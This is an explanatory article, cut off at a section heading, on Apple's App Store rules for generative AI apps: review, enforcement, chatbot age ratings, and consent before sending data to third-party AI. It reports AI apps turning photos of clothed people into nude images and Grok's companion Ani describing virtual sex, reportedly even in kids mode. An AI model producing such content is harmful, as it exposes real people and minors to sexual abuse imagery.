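# Apple's App Store rules for generative AI apps and its removal of nudify apps

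## How Apple reviews AI apps and punishes violations

The App Store is Apple's online store for iPhone and iPad software. It has more than 850 million visitors a week across 175 storefronts, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). In the European Union and Japan, developers can also offer iPhone apps through rival marketplaces. Elsewhere most people can install only what Apple has approved, so Apple's rules also govern other companies' generative AI apps, which use an AI model to produce text, pictures, video or sound in response to a user's input. Examples include chatbots, image generators and photo editors. One kind that Apple bans is the "nudify" app, which turns a photo of a clothed real person into a fake nude.

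Developers, from hobbyists to the largest technology companies, join the Apple Developer Program, accept its licence agreement and upload their apps through a website, App Store Connect. An Apple team, App Review, checks each app and every later update before release. Developers have to give the team full access, which means a working demo account if the app has a login, running servers, and notes explaining any features that aren't obvious. On its developer help page, *App Review*, Apple attributes over 40% of unresolved issues to crashes, placeholder text, missing information and other signs of an incomplete submission.

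Apple uses AI to compare apps with one another and to flag suspicious changes in updates, which helps human reviewers make judgements. *App Store Moves From Phil Schiller to Eddy Cue*, by the Mac developer Michael Tsai (2026), quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, who traces the human reviews to a promise Phil Schiller made to Steve Jobs that a person would review every app. Schiller was the executive who oversaw the store until August 2026.

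Apple now has to keep that promise while over 1,000 apps arrive every hour, a figure it gave at its June 2026 developer conference, according to Burkhardt's *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (2026). Apple says that, on average, it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours. But some small and mid-sized game studios described waits of several weeks in Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). They spoke anonymously, and nobody has measured how common such waits are.

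### What the guidelines forbid

App Review checks apps against Apple's public *App Review Guidelines*, which has five parts: Safety, Performance, Business, Design and Legal. The version in force in April 2026, last revised on February 6, hardly mentions AI. Guideline 5.1.2(i) requires apps to get permission before sharing personal data with "third-party AI", and 4.7 covers chatbots, along with mini games and other software that isn't in the app's own package. Otherwise, Apple judges AI apps by their content and their developers' conduct, so a pornographic image breaks the same rule whether it is a photograph or AI-generated.

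Guideline 1.1 is a broad ban on content that is offensive, upsetting, "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy", with seven numbered examples. The most important for image generators is 1.1.4, which covers "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Apple defines this as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" meant to arouse "erotic rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings". The definition applies whether or not the person pictured is real or agreed to appear. A fake picture of a classmate in underwear might not be explicit enough to break 1.1.4 and still break 1.1.1, which covers mean-spirited content likely to humiliate a particular person.

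Guideline 1.2 requires apps with user-generated content to have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it and get a timely response, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Apple can also remove, without notice, an app that people end up using mainly for pornography, bullying or the "objectification of real people". The rule clearly covers an AI image app with a public gallery. It is less clear whether it covers an app that returns each picture only to the person who asked for it, because Apple wrote the filtering requirement for material "posted to the app".

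Guideline 2.3.1 requires developers to be honest with Apple and users, and forbids "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Developers must describe each new feature specifically in their notes to the reviewer and make sure the reviewer can access it. Apple rejects generic descriptions, and it can remove developers from its developer program for egregious or repeated violations.

### An AI photo editor in review

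Suppose a small company submits an AI photo editor. The user picks a photo and types an instruction, and the app sends both to a server, where an image model makes the new picture. The software on the phone does little more than collect the input and display the result.

A reviewer who opens this app can compare it with its description and screenshots, look through the ready-made styles and sample prompts, and check that a permission screen appears before the app sends a photo to another company's AI. The reviewer can also type a few sexual requests to see whether the filter blocks them. If the app has a gallery, the reviewer can check it for report and block buttons.

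It is much harder for a reviewer to judge what the model will do for everyone else. If the filter fails on one sexual request in 200, a reviewer who tries 20 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, while a thousand such requests a day from the public would produce about five explicit pictures a day. The reviewer also can't inspect the filter's settings on the server, and the company can loosen them the next day without submitting anything to Apple. The company can also use the server to show different features on different phones. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an essay by Lex Friedman that makes the general point that apps that take their features from the developer's server can behave differently the day after approval.

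Two very different companies could both pass review. One has an honest product whose filter sometimes fails, and each failure breaks guideline 1.1.4. The other hides an undressing feature behind a server switch, which also breaks 2.3.1. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple wrote a separate rule for this kind of bait-and-switch in October 2026. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) concludes that App Review can only police such deception afterwards. That is a slight overstatement, since Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features in 2025. But a reviewer can find little when the feature is not in the app package and the server keeps it switched off during review.

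Apple does have an older rule against apps that change themselves, guideline 2.5.2, which bars an app from downloading or running code that alters its own features or those of other apps. In early 2026 Apple enforced it against "vibe coding" apps, which write software from a plain-language prompt. It blocked updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode, and on March 26 removed a third, Anything, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Apple said it has no rule against vibe coding itself, but that these apps must obey 2.5.2 like any other. It also cited a licence clause against downloaded code that changes an app's primary purpose, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps*. Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, said that he had tried to comply by moving the previews of users' new apps into a web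 browser, and that Apple rejected this update and then pulled the app. Replit argued that its previews ran in an isolated virtual machine, much as social media apps open links, according to the site VibecodedThis. Anything returned on April 3, though index.vn, citing TechCrunch, reports a second removal. Guideline 2.5.2 does not cover a new model on the photo editor's server, because the model sends back pictures and the rule is about code.

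### Apple's figures for 2025

Apple published its latest enforcement figures in May 2026.

| What Apple counted in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed (new apps and updates) | over 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | over 2 million |
| Rejections for privacy violations | over 443,000 |
| Rejections for spam, copying or misleading users | over 371,000 |
| Rejections for hidden or undocumented features | over 22,000 |
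| Apps removed for bait-and-switch | nearly 59,000 |
| Developer accounts terminated over fraud concerns | 193,000 |

App Review thus rejected more than one in five submissions. The total works out to about 1,040 submissions an hour, the rate Apple gave at its conference.

The figures are nearly useless for AI apps because Apple gave no count of AI apps submitted, rejected or removed, and no count for sexual content under 1.1.4. The bait-and-switch number is not evidence of action against nudify apps, since Apple describes that category as puzzle games, calculators and similar apps that changed after approval to commit financial fraud. Apple also didn't report how many developers appealed or how many won, so the error rate for the 193,000 terminations is unknown.

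### From rejection to termination

Rejection is the mildest penalty. The app or update does not go live, and App Review names the guidelines it thinks the submission breaks. The developer can write back, book a 30-minute video call, or change the app and resubmit. Repeated rejection under the same guideline makes later reviews slower. Apple promises not to delay bug fixes for an app already on the store over other violations, unless those violations raise legal or safety issues. Based on developers' complaints, Friedman thinks Apple has not kept that promise.

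In June 2026 Apple added an enforcement procedure to guideline 1.2, which MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* reproduces. When Apple finds forbidden content in an app, it asks the developer to delete it and submit a plan for doing better. If the response is poor, Apple can remove the app until the developer shows improvement. In egregious or repeated cases, Apple can remove the app immediately and expel the developer.

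When Apple terminates a developer's account, it removes all of the developer's apps. One company reports in *Our App Store Rejection Appeal* that trouble over DreamGF, its AI girlfriend app, led to it also losing a song-making app and a note-taking app. Apple's written grounds for termination include trying to trick the review process and "repeated manipulative or misleading behavior". The termination notices that developers have published cite section 3.2(f) of the licence agreement.

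Apple's procedures for appeal and reinstatement are reasonable if the developer knows what the offence was. Developers appeal to the App Review Board. They get one appeal for each rejected submission and must give specific reasons why the app complies. An expelled developer can also send Apple a written plan of improvements, and Apple may restore the account once it has approved the plan and confirmed the changes.

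### The dispute over discretion

Apple openly leaves much of app review to judgement. The introduction to its guidelines borrows a Supreme Court justice's line on where the limit lies: "I'll know it when I see it". Shoemaker, who led App Review until 2016 according to Game World Observer, says he wrote the guidelines and kept them vague on purpose. In essays that Tsai quotes at length, he explains that reviewers needed room to judge new kinds of apps "without a rulebook bad actors could lawyer around". Image generators are a fair argument for his approach, since Apple could apply guideline 1.1.4 to them without amending it. But Shoemaker's condition is that the reviewer must tell the developer what violation they saw. Otherwise, a developer can lose all its apps for misreading a vague rule.

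Shoemaker believes Apple has stopped meeting the condition. He says it sent the developer of an AI photo app a 3.2(f) notice that alleged a pattern of manipulative or misleading behaviour and listed what such behaviour can include. According to Shoemaker, the developer had done none of the things listed, and the letter "names no app, no build, no date, and no screenshot". He writes that in his day a separate fraud team issued such terminations, and only for real fraud, such as payment schemes or fake reviews. Since about the middle of 2026, he says, he has seen App Review issue them itself, with no apparent oversight. He worries that the same people who are tired of a developer's tenth resubmission now also decide whether that developer was dishonest.

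There is no known public reply from Apple on this case. Apple generally says that terminations keep fraudulent developers away from users and honest competitors. On rejections, it concedes in its guidelines that "nobody's perfect" and refers developers to the appeal process.

Posts on Apple's developer forum support part of Shoemaker's story. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, the makers of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, say their notice cited repeated violations of the guidelines in an attempt to evade review. That reason concerns dealings with App Review and doesn't mention payments or fake ratings, which fits what Shoemaker describes. But the notice is dated January 25, 2026, some months before the change he reports. *15-year account flagged for termination over one unreleased app* attributes the threat to four or five rejections of a single unreleased app. All these people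 have an obvious interest in looking innocent, and none of their accounts includes App Review's evidence.

Apple also sent vague notices before 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Developer Accounts Removed*, quotes Viktor Seraleev, who received a 3.2(f) notice in August 2023 that did not specify which of his apps was at fault; he appealed and lost. A developer Tsai quoted in 2020 said the review team explained the problem, web links that opened inside his app, only after a tweet drew attention. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs* reports that Shoemaker himself had earlier accused Apple of terminating innocent developers for fraud without showing evidence. That accusation is hard to reconcile with his praise for a fraud team whose job was evidence. The complaint about unexplained notices is much better supported than the claim that App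 Review now decides these cases alone, which would be new in 2026 and comes only from Shoemaker, who left Apple a decade ago and is judging from outside.

Guessing what App Review objects to is risky for developers whose AI apps come close to Apple's limits on sexual content. In *3.2(f) triggered*, the developer of Pocket Love, an AI roleplay app, recounts how App Review kept sending a generic "overtly sexual" message. The developer changed the images, voice-overs and menus a little each time, raised the age rating to 18+ and resubmitted. Apple warns in its guidelines that repeated rejections will slow a review, and this developer eventually faced termination. Asking App Review for specifics before resubmitting is the obvious precaution, but the Pocket Love developer had already had a call with the team.

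## Reviewing chatbot apps and rating them for age

Every app on the App Store has an age rating, the minimum age shown on its store page. Someone can watch a film once and rate it because it is the same at every showing, but a chatbot's rating is a forecast of what users will see. Its replies depend on the question, the earlier conversation and a model that the developer can replace after approval. One person may use it for homework and another for erotic stories.

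### The BlueMail dispute

In early 2023, App Review blocked an update to BlueMail, an email app from the New Jersey company Blix. The update added a feature that used ChatGPT to draft messages from the user's earlier emails and calendar. ChannelNews' *Apple Blocks ChatGPT Email App From App Store* reports that App Review told Blix the app "does not appear to include content filtering at this time". BlueMail was rated 4+, and Apple wanted Blix either to raise the rating to 17+, then the highest available, or to add a filter, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023).

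Blix's co-founder, Ben Volach, replied that BlueMail already had a filter and that Blix had described it in its submission. He also hinted that Apple was treating other apps with AI features less harshly, according to Digital Trends. The Android version was released with no age restriction (Fortune, 2023). Blix was not a neutral complainant, 9to5Mac points out, since it had helped found a group that campaigns against Apple's commission, and a court had dismissed its patent suit over Apple's sign-in feature. Apple reportedly approved the update soon afterwards, based on Blix's assurance that the app moderated its output.

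It was odd to ask for a 17+ rating on an email app, because any inbox already shows whatever strangers send to it. But the choice Apple offered, to limit what the model produces or limit who uses it, is sensible for chatbots in general. Apple limits who uses its own conversational assistant, Siri AI, by closing it to users under 13, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

### How Apple calculates a rating

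The developer fills in a questionnaire in App Store Connect, which Apple's *Set an app age rating* describes step by step:

1. The developer ticks the controls the app has, such as parental controls or age checks, and capabilities such as open web access.
2. For each kind of sensitive content, the developer says how often it appears. A few questions, such as the one on gambling, need only a yes or no.
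3. Apple calculates a global rating from the answers, plus separate ratings for countries with their own rules.
4. The developer can raise the result. If the app's terms of use set a higher minimum age than Apple's calculation, the developer has to raise it.

Developers can't lower the rating, although Brazil and South Korea have official bodies whose ratings can replace Apple's. Guideline 2.3.6 requires honest answers to the age rating questions and warns that a wrong rating might surprise customers or "trigger an inquiry from government regulators". Under 2.3.8, the icon and screenshots must suit a 4+ audience whatever the app's rating, so an adult companion app can't use suggestive pictures there.

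Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* calls the rating a "recommended minimum age". It restricts a child's access only through parental controls. A parent who limits a child's phone to apps rated 13+ or below blocks those rated 16+ and 18+, but a chatbot mistakenly rated 9+ is still allowed.

Until July 2025, the App Store's age ratings were 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+. Apple then dropped 12+ and 17+, added 13+, 16+ and 18+, and re-rated every existing app using the developer's earlier answers to its age-rating questions, according to MacRumors (2025). Developers had until January 31, 2026 to answer the new questions. Devices running software older than iOS 26 and the matching versions of Apple's other operating systems still use the old ratings.

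The table picks out the answers most likely to matter for a chatbot, from Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*.

| Rating | Answers that lead to it |
|---|---|
| 4+ | Advertising; messaging between users; user-generated content |
| 9+ | Infrequent swearing; infrequent suggestive themes; health or wellness topics |
| 13+ | Frequent swearing; infrequent sexual content; infrequent medical information; infrequent references to alcohol or drugs |
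| 16+ | Frequent suggestive themes; frequent medical information; unrestricted web access |
| 18+ | Frequent sexual content; frequent references to alcohol or drugs; dating or a romantic virtual companion |
| Not allowed on the App Store | Any graphic sexual content or nudity |

With the 2025 overhaul, Apple reminded developers to consider how "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" affect how often sensitive content appears, but the questionnaire has no question simply about whether an app contains a chatbot. On November 16, 2026, Apple added two content descriptors, "Shared Location" and "Dating and Relationships". The second covers dating apps and any "virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content".

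### Rating a companion chatbot

Suppose a developer builds an app with a single character that remembers the user, chats about the day and flirts if the user wants. The app has no web browser or public feed, and users can't contact one another, so its capabilities alone would rate it 4+. The character swears now and then and gives advice on sleep and diet, which raises the rating to 9+. It also talks about drinking and sometimes answers questions about medication, which raises it to 13+.

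Flirting can affect a chatbot app's age rating because Apple counts "erotic or sensual dialog" as sexual content. The app is rated 13+ if such dialog is infrequent and 18+ if it is frequent, but Apple's definitions don't set a number that separates the two. If one conversation in 200 turns erotic, the developer can honestly call this infrequent, even though those conversations may all belong to a few users who have them every night. Before November 2026, a developer could have defended a 13+ rating by pointing to the average across all users.

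Under the new descriptor, frequency no longer affects this app's rating. An app with a persistent character that engages in romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated", is rated at least 18+, which becomes A18 in Brazil and 19+ in South Korea. Developers must answer the new question when they next submit an update or edit the questionnaire, and for all apps by January 12, 2027. A companion app not updated since mid-November may therefore still show its old rating in December 2026.

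A general assistant that will play a lover if someone asks is harder to classify. Apple refers to a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion", and a role that lasts for one conversation may not count as persistent. Developers could reasonably answer either way, but those who answer cautiously lose every teenage user whose parents have set a limit.

An 18+ rating doesn't permit graphic sexual content either, and raising the rating to 18+ didn't end Pocket Love's rejections.

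### Apps that host other people's chatbots

Some apps offer a library of chatbots, many of them made by outsiders. Guideline 4.7 makes the host app's developer responsible for all of them, and one chatbot that breaks the guidelines can get the whole app rejected. The filtering, reporting and blocking duties of guideline 1.2 also apply. The developer must get a user's consent each time before sharing data with an individual chatbot, and must provide an index linking to every chatbot in the app.

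Under guideline 4.7.5, if a library has a 13+ rating and one of its characters is suitable only for adults, the developer must give users a way to identify that character and must restrict underage users' access to it "based on verified or declared age". Guideline 1.2.1(a) has the same requirement for "creator" apps, in which a community of users makes content for others.

Both texts date from the revision of November 13, 2025, but only 1.2.1(a) was a new guideline. Apple presented the change to 4.7.5 as a clarification, and a copy of the April 2024 guidelines on cur.at shows that 4.7 already covered chatbots and included a 4.7.5. The revision also loosened one requirement for creator apps. Under the 2024 guidelines, they had to take the age rating of their highest-rated content. Now a creator app can have a lower rating than some of its content, as long as it keeps younger users away from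 that content.

A library probably can't use this arrangement for romantic companions. Apple rates apps that "include" them 18+ and mentions no exception for companions behind an age check, but it created a separate answer for developers who switch off social feeds for under-13s. The safest reading is that one romantic character makes the whole library 18+.

The other weak point is the word "declared". A developer can use Apple's Declared Age Range API, a programming interface that gives an app the user's age range rather than a birth date. But the guideline doesn't require this tool, and a birth date typed by the user also counts as a declared age, so a twelve-year-old can get past the check by typing a false one.

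In June 2026 Apple added the sentence "Make sure kids are getting age-appropriate experiences inside your app" to the introduction of the guidelines. Guideline 4.7.5 did not change, according to a line-by-line comparison by ConductAtlas (2026). The new sentence is unnumbered and prescribes no method, so it gives a chatbot developer little to act on, but it makes clear that Apple expects more than a correct label on the store page.

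### When ratings are wrong

Apple's system depends on developers knowing what their apps can do and disclosing it. This can fail badly, as it has with nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, tested apps from Apple's and Google's stores in early 2026. *Dangerous by Design*, the report it published in April, identified 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors.

That figure combines both stores without a breakdown and includes apps that only put women in bikinis or other scanty clothing, so it doesn't show how many mistakes Apple made. Nearly all the apps with low age ratings that the report names are on Google Play, where the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings.

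*Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project's January report, has better evidence about Apple. The video generator DreamFace was rated 9+ on the App Store and 13 and up on Google Play. It turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her dancing topless, though the report doesn't specify which store's version the testers used. Apple rated two more apps, Collart and Swapify, 12+, but the testers got their nude results from the Google Play versions. They did get a nude image on an iPhone from the face-swap app RemakeFace, which Apple had rated 17+.

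Some developers raised their apps' age ratings only after the tests exposed what the apps could produce. An app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat was rated 16+ in the App Store when it produced a topless picture from a tester's photo. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he had used xAI's Grok to generate images and had not known it could produce anything so extreme. He tightened the moderation, renamed the app Chat AI - Simple AI and raised the rating to 18+. He may well have been surprised, but the original name and 16+ rating together gave reviewers good reason to test the app more thoroughly.

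Raising an app's age rating would also not make a nudify feature acceptable, since Apple bans such features for adults too. Apple declined to comment on the April report and did not answer the group's question about why it approves apps with these features for minors.

Companion chatbots have caused a similar dispute. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app, which was then rated 12+. One was Ani, an anime-style woman in a corset. The journalist Casey Newton tested Ani and found it "more than willing to describe virtual sex", 9to5Mac reported. IBTimes UK reported that some users said Ani stayed active in the app's kids mode, while the app's foul-mouthed red panda was filtered more strictly. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, called for Ani's removal, according to The Christian Post.

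By January 2026 the rating was 13+, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families. The change probably wasn't a response to Ani, because Apple had abolished 12+ and 13+ was the nearest replacement. Sexual conversation on request is hard to reconcile with 13+, which allows such content only infrequently. Grok's terms require parental permission for users aged 13 to 17, but Common Sense Media found that xAI doesn't enforce this and asks only for a self-reported birth date.

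Apple is not known to have publicly explained Grok's rating. Its documented intervention concerned sexualized images. According to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), Apple demanded a moderation plan and rejected xAI's first fix as insufficient. If the app still includes Ani, the new descriptor should raise its rating to 18+ by January 12, 2027.

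### Age-verification laws for app stores

Texas's app age verification law, SB 2420, goes further than Apple's own rules. It was due to start on January 1, 2026, but a district court suspended it. An appeals court lifted the suspension, and Apple began applying the law on June 4. The Supreme Court then declined to block it while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). In August the appeals court heard arguments that depend on how the law defines app stores (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*). The law remained in force after that hearing, which is the latest known step in the case.

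Anyone in Texas who opens a new Apple Account must confirm whether they are at least 18. A minor's account must join a family group, and a parent must approve every app download and purchase. Parents can later withdraw approval of an app. Developers must use Apple's tools to receive users' age categories and to ask for consent again after a "significant change" to an app, or risk a $10,000 penalty, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026).

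The age category is the most useful part for chatbot apps, because it is a better basis for the restriction in 4.7.5 than a birth date that a user types into a form. The consent rule should also matter when a developer adds a romantic companion to a homework helper. That looks like a significant change, but Apple lets the developer decide whether it counts as one.

Apple objects that the law makes people hand over sensitive personal information even to download a weather app. People worried about chatbots might object that the law does too little. It exempts existing accounts, so a 15-year-old who opened one in 2025 can download a companion app as before. Nobody checks the chatbot's replies under this law, so a parent deciding whether to approve an app still has to rely on a rating based on the developer's answers.

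Apple expected similar laws to take effect in Utah and Louisiana during 2026. Developers with users in either state should check the current law there, since the Texas rulings don't settle it.

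## Getting permission before personal data goes to third-party AI

Many generative AI apps send the questions and photos people enter to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose model produces the result. The data often passes through the developer's own server first. For example, Titech, an app that gives clinics AI previews of cosmetic treatments, takes photos of a face from the front and both sides. It may send them to the developer's server and then to OpenAI, according to the developer's post *App Review Rejections for Face Photo / AI Cosmetic Analysis App*.

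To the user, this looks like the work of a single app. Before November 2025, users could check the app's privacy policy to find out whether a second company received the photo. Apple's guidelines already required permission for sharing personal data, but they didn't mention AI companies.

### The sentence Apple added

Apple added one sentence to guideline 5.1.2(i) on November 13, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*.

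| | Older text | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Required before an app uses, transmits or shares personal data | Must be "explicit" before data goes to a third party |
| Information | Users must have access to information about how and where the app will use their data | Developers must "clearly disclose" where they share it |
| AI | No mention | Names "third-party AI" as a kind of third party |
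| Exception where the law allows use without permission | Yes | None stated |

The change mostly clarifies an existing rule. A developer who sent people's notes to OpenAI in October 2025 without asking was already breaking it. In the log reprinted in 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines to crack down on copycat apps*, Apple wrote "clarifies" beside this change and "new guideline" beside two others made that day. Sifaoui (2025) wrote in *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* that Apple "now requires" disclosure, and Cult of Mac noted that Apple had never before singled out AI companies in its store policies.

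The new text requires developers to ask for permission more openly. The words "clearly" and "explicit" rule out two arguments the older text left open: that a link to the privacy policy gave users "access to information", and that anyone who accepted the terms of service had given permission.

The new sentence also lacks the older one's legal exception, which could matter in the EU. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, lets companies process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", and the older sentence allows for that. Read strictly, the new sentence means a European developer with a lawful basis must still ask before sending personal data to third-party AI. Apple is not known to have confirmed this reading.

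The wording was the same in April 2026, and Apple did not list 5.1.2(i) among its changes that October. Apple can remove an app that shares data without consent and expel its developer from the developer program.

### What App Review asks for

The rejection notices that developers have posted are more useful than the guideline. In the standard version, which appears in *My App Review Rejection*, App Review cites 5.1.2(i) together with 5.1.1(i), the guideline on privacy policies, and makes four demands:

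- Tell the user what data the app will send.
- Name the recipient.
- Get the user's permission before sending anything.
- Describe all collection and use of data in the privacy policy, and confirm that any third party protects the data equally well.

The last demand makes the developer vouch for another company, so the developer should read the AI provider's terms before agreeing to it.

App Review sometimes shortens the notice to fit the app. According to *App Rejected due to third Party AI Service* (2026), a developer who already had a consent screen received a notice that cited only the missing description of the data and its recipient. In a separate thread, also called *App Rejected due to third Party AI Service* (2026), the notice listed only the permission requirement. Comparing a notice with the full version may therefore show a developer what the reviewer thought was missing.

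In *Guidelines 5.1.1(i) Help Needed*, the developer of a face-scanning app reports about a dozen rejections and insists that the app does everything Apple asked. But the app displayed the line "By using Facial Scanning you agree to our Privacy Policy and Terms", which treats use as agreement and makes users look elsewhere for the details.

GymFusion, a fitness app, had a permission screen that listed the data, named Anthropic and let the user decline. App Review still rejected it repeatedly because reviewers found no prompt "on launch or anywhere else in the app". According to *Rejected a couple of time for 5.1.1/5.1.2*, the developer spent over a month on eight submissions before another forum user questioned a condition in the code. The developer concluded that this condition had hidden the screen from reviewers.

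The developer of Tenkobo, which uses Google's Gemini, also said the disclosures were already there and sent App Review a video to prove it (*iOS App Review*). In a second thread, *Help! App Review Stuck in Guidelines … Loop*, the same developer reported success after App Review gave detailed feedback, called the iPhone app more polished than the Android version, and planned to copy the improvements to Android. The reviewers apparently had a valid objection that they hadn't made clear in their standard notice.

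### Adding summaries to a note-taking app

Suppose a note-taking app adds a "Summarize" button. The app sends the note to the developer's server, which passes it to OpenAI. The developer first writes this notice:

> By using Summaries you agree to our Privacy Policy and Terms.

It would fail for the same reasons as the face-scanning app's line. A notice with the text "We work with trusted AI partners to improve your notes" and an OK button would also fail, because it leaves out who the partner is and what data the partner gets.

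A better notice appears the first time the user taps the button, before any text leaves the phone:

> **Send this note to OpenAI?**
>
> To write a summary, we send the full text of your note to OpenAI, a separate company that runs the AI model. We will do this each time you tap Summarize. We don't send your other notes. You can turn this off in Settings.
>
> Privacy policy
>
> **Allow** / **Don't allow**

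This should pass if it is true and matches the privacy policy. That is an inference from the notices, since Apple is not known to have published approved wording. The developer should also tell App Review how to reach the prompt. GymFusion's reviewer looked for a prompt "anywhere else in the app", which suggests that it doesn't have to appear at launch.

If the user taps "Don't allow", the app sends nothing and everything else keeps working. Apple forbids developers from tricking or forcing people into allowing unnecessary data access, and asks them to offer an alternative where possible. In this case, the alternative could be a summary from a smaller model on the phone. The app must also make it easy to withdraw permission later.

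Under guideline 5.1.1(ii), paid features must not depend on the user granting access to data. Taken literally, this would ban charging for summaries, or for any cloud AI, because OpenAI can't summarize a note it never receives. Apple evidently doesn't read it that way, since Tenkobo's AI feature was a premium add-on. The sensible reading is that the developer may charge for summaries but may not require users to share notes with OpenAI to get paid folders or storage.

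### Where the rule is unclear

App Review writes in its standard notice that putting the information only in the privacy policy or the terms of service "is not sufficient".

Apple has only partly answered whether developers need permission to share anonymized data. Guideline 5.1.1(ii) requires consent for collecting user data even if the developer considers it anonymous, but the sentence on third-party AI covers "personal data", which the guideline doesn't define. A developer could argue that a note stripped of its account name isn't personal data. That argument is weak for free text because a note about a court hearing or an illness can identify its writer without a name. The developer has to ask for consent to collect the note anyway, so it makes sense to cover the AI company in the same request.

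When the rule appeared, iGeeksBlog's *Apple’s New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data* pointed out that it was unclear whether it applied to models that run on the phone. The new sentence presumably does not cover them, because no third party receives any data. In its notice, App Review tells developers whose apps send nothing to third-party AI to reply and confirm this, which supports that reading. According to *Privacy, personalization, and App Store expectations*, one developer asked Apple how to disclose a mix of cloud and on-device AI, but the staff were running a session on another topic and suggested asking in the main forums.

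The same inference applies to a developer who runs a model on its own servers, although the developer still needs consent to collect the data. It doesn't apply if those servers pass the data to OpenAI, because OpenAI still receives it. It also doesn't apply if the data goes to an AI company in the same corporate group, since Apple includes parent companies and subsidiaries among the third parties a privacy policy must cover. Apple is not known to have addressed developers who run their own models on rented cloud machines. Naming the cloud company would be the cautious choice.

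Some developers try to solve the problem with contract language. *Reply to App Rejected due to third Party AI Service* (2026) recounts three rejections of an update that changed only the app's store images, followed by approval. The developer had added a consent screen and rewritten the privacy policy to say that it didn't share data with third-party AI providers, but in the release notes it named Google's Vertex AI as the processor of users' messages and financial data. This is a poor model because App Review asks who the data is "sent to", and the data goes to Google however the contract describes the arrangement. The developer changed several things at once, so the approval doesn't show that App Review accepted the policy's new wording.

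The rejections over store images also show that App Review can raise the issue during any update, even if the AI feature is old. The guideline has no exemption for apps already on the store. Guideline 5.1.2(ii) also requires developers to get further consent before using data for a new purpose, unless the law explicitly allows it. Permission to back up notes in 2023 therefore doesn't cover sending them to OpenAI for a new AI feature in 2026. By the same logic, a developer who switches from OpenAI to another provider should ask again, but Apple is not known to have said so.

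Apple bars apps in the Kids Category, the App Store's section for children's apps, from sending personally identifiable information to third parties, even with permission.

### Google's version

Google made a similar change to its rules for Android apps in 2026. The requirements for outside code in its *User Data* policy, including those on limited use, disclosure and consent, now also apply to "third-party AI integrations". Google told developers that this was a clarification and that enforcement would stay the same. The notice probably went out in July, because it gave developers at least 30 days to comply with other changes and the first deadline in Google's *Play policies* was August 26.

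Google requires a prominent notice and consent inside the app only when the use of sensitive data "may not be within the reasonable expectation of the user". A developer could argue that anyone who taps "Summarize with AI" expects the note to go to an AI service. Apple's sentence has no such exception. Google also doesn't explicitly require the notice to name the recipient, although the app's privacy policy must disclose the parties that receive personal data.

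Google defines agreement more precisely than Apple does. The user has to tap a button, tick a box or do something similar, and leaving the screen doesn't count. A notice written to satisfy Apple's App Review, with a real choice between two buttons, should work on both stores, but one written for Google may be too vague for Apple.

### What permission can't do

Apple's rule binds the developers who submit apps, while its own AI features, including Siri AI, run under the Apple Intelligence terms. Competitors might understandably object. Apple has a partial defence, because no third party receives the data when Apple runs a model itself, and the new sentence doesn't apply to outside developers who run their own models either. But few small developers can afford to run a model as good as OpenAI's.

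The defence doesn't cover requests that Apple's features pass to ChatGPT. These go to OpenAI's servers under OpenAI's privacy policy, but only when the user chooses to use ChatGPT, according to ConductAtlas' *Third-Party Model Integration and ChatGPT Extension*. The fair test is whether Apple tells users as much at that moment as it requires other developers to tell theirs. Apple is not known to have replied publicly to this objection.

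Another weakness is that people may tap "Allow" without reading. They are probably more likely to read a short question when they use the AI feature than a long screen when they open the app, but there is no known measurement of whether Apple's rule changes what people share.

App Review also can't see where a developer's server forwards the data. It tells developers that their app "appears to share" data with an AI service and asks them to correct it if that is wrong. A dishonest developer can deny using one. The posted notices come from developers who got caught or misunderstood the rule, so they don't show how many apps send data to AI companies without users' permission.

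An accurate notice about data sharing does not limit what the model produces. Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat made a topless picture for the Tech Transparency Project. The app first displayed a notice that its service provider, xAI, might process chats and uploaded images. The tester tapped "continue" and then asked for the picture. The notice came close to what App Review asks for, because it named the data and the recipient before the app made the image.

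The tester had used an AI-generated photo, so no real person was exposed. If someone uploaded a classmate's photo, the user, not the classmate, would tap "continue". Guideline 5.1.2(i) forbids the use of "someone's personal data without first obtaining their permission", which ought to mean the classmate's permission. But App Review's notices mention only the user's data and permission, and an app has no practical way to ask someone who isn't there.

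## Finding and removing nudify apps

Journalists, a watchdog group, university researchers and a city attorney have found nudify apps on the App Store. Most of the publicly known removals came after one of them told Apple about the apps.

### Three apps in April 2024

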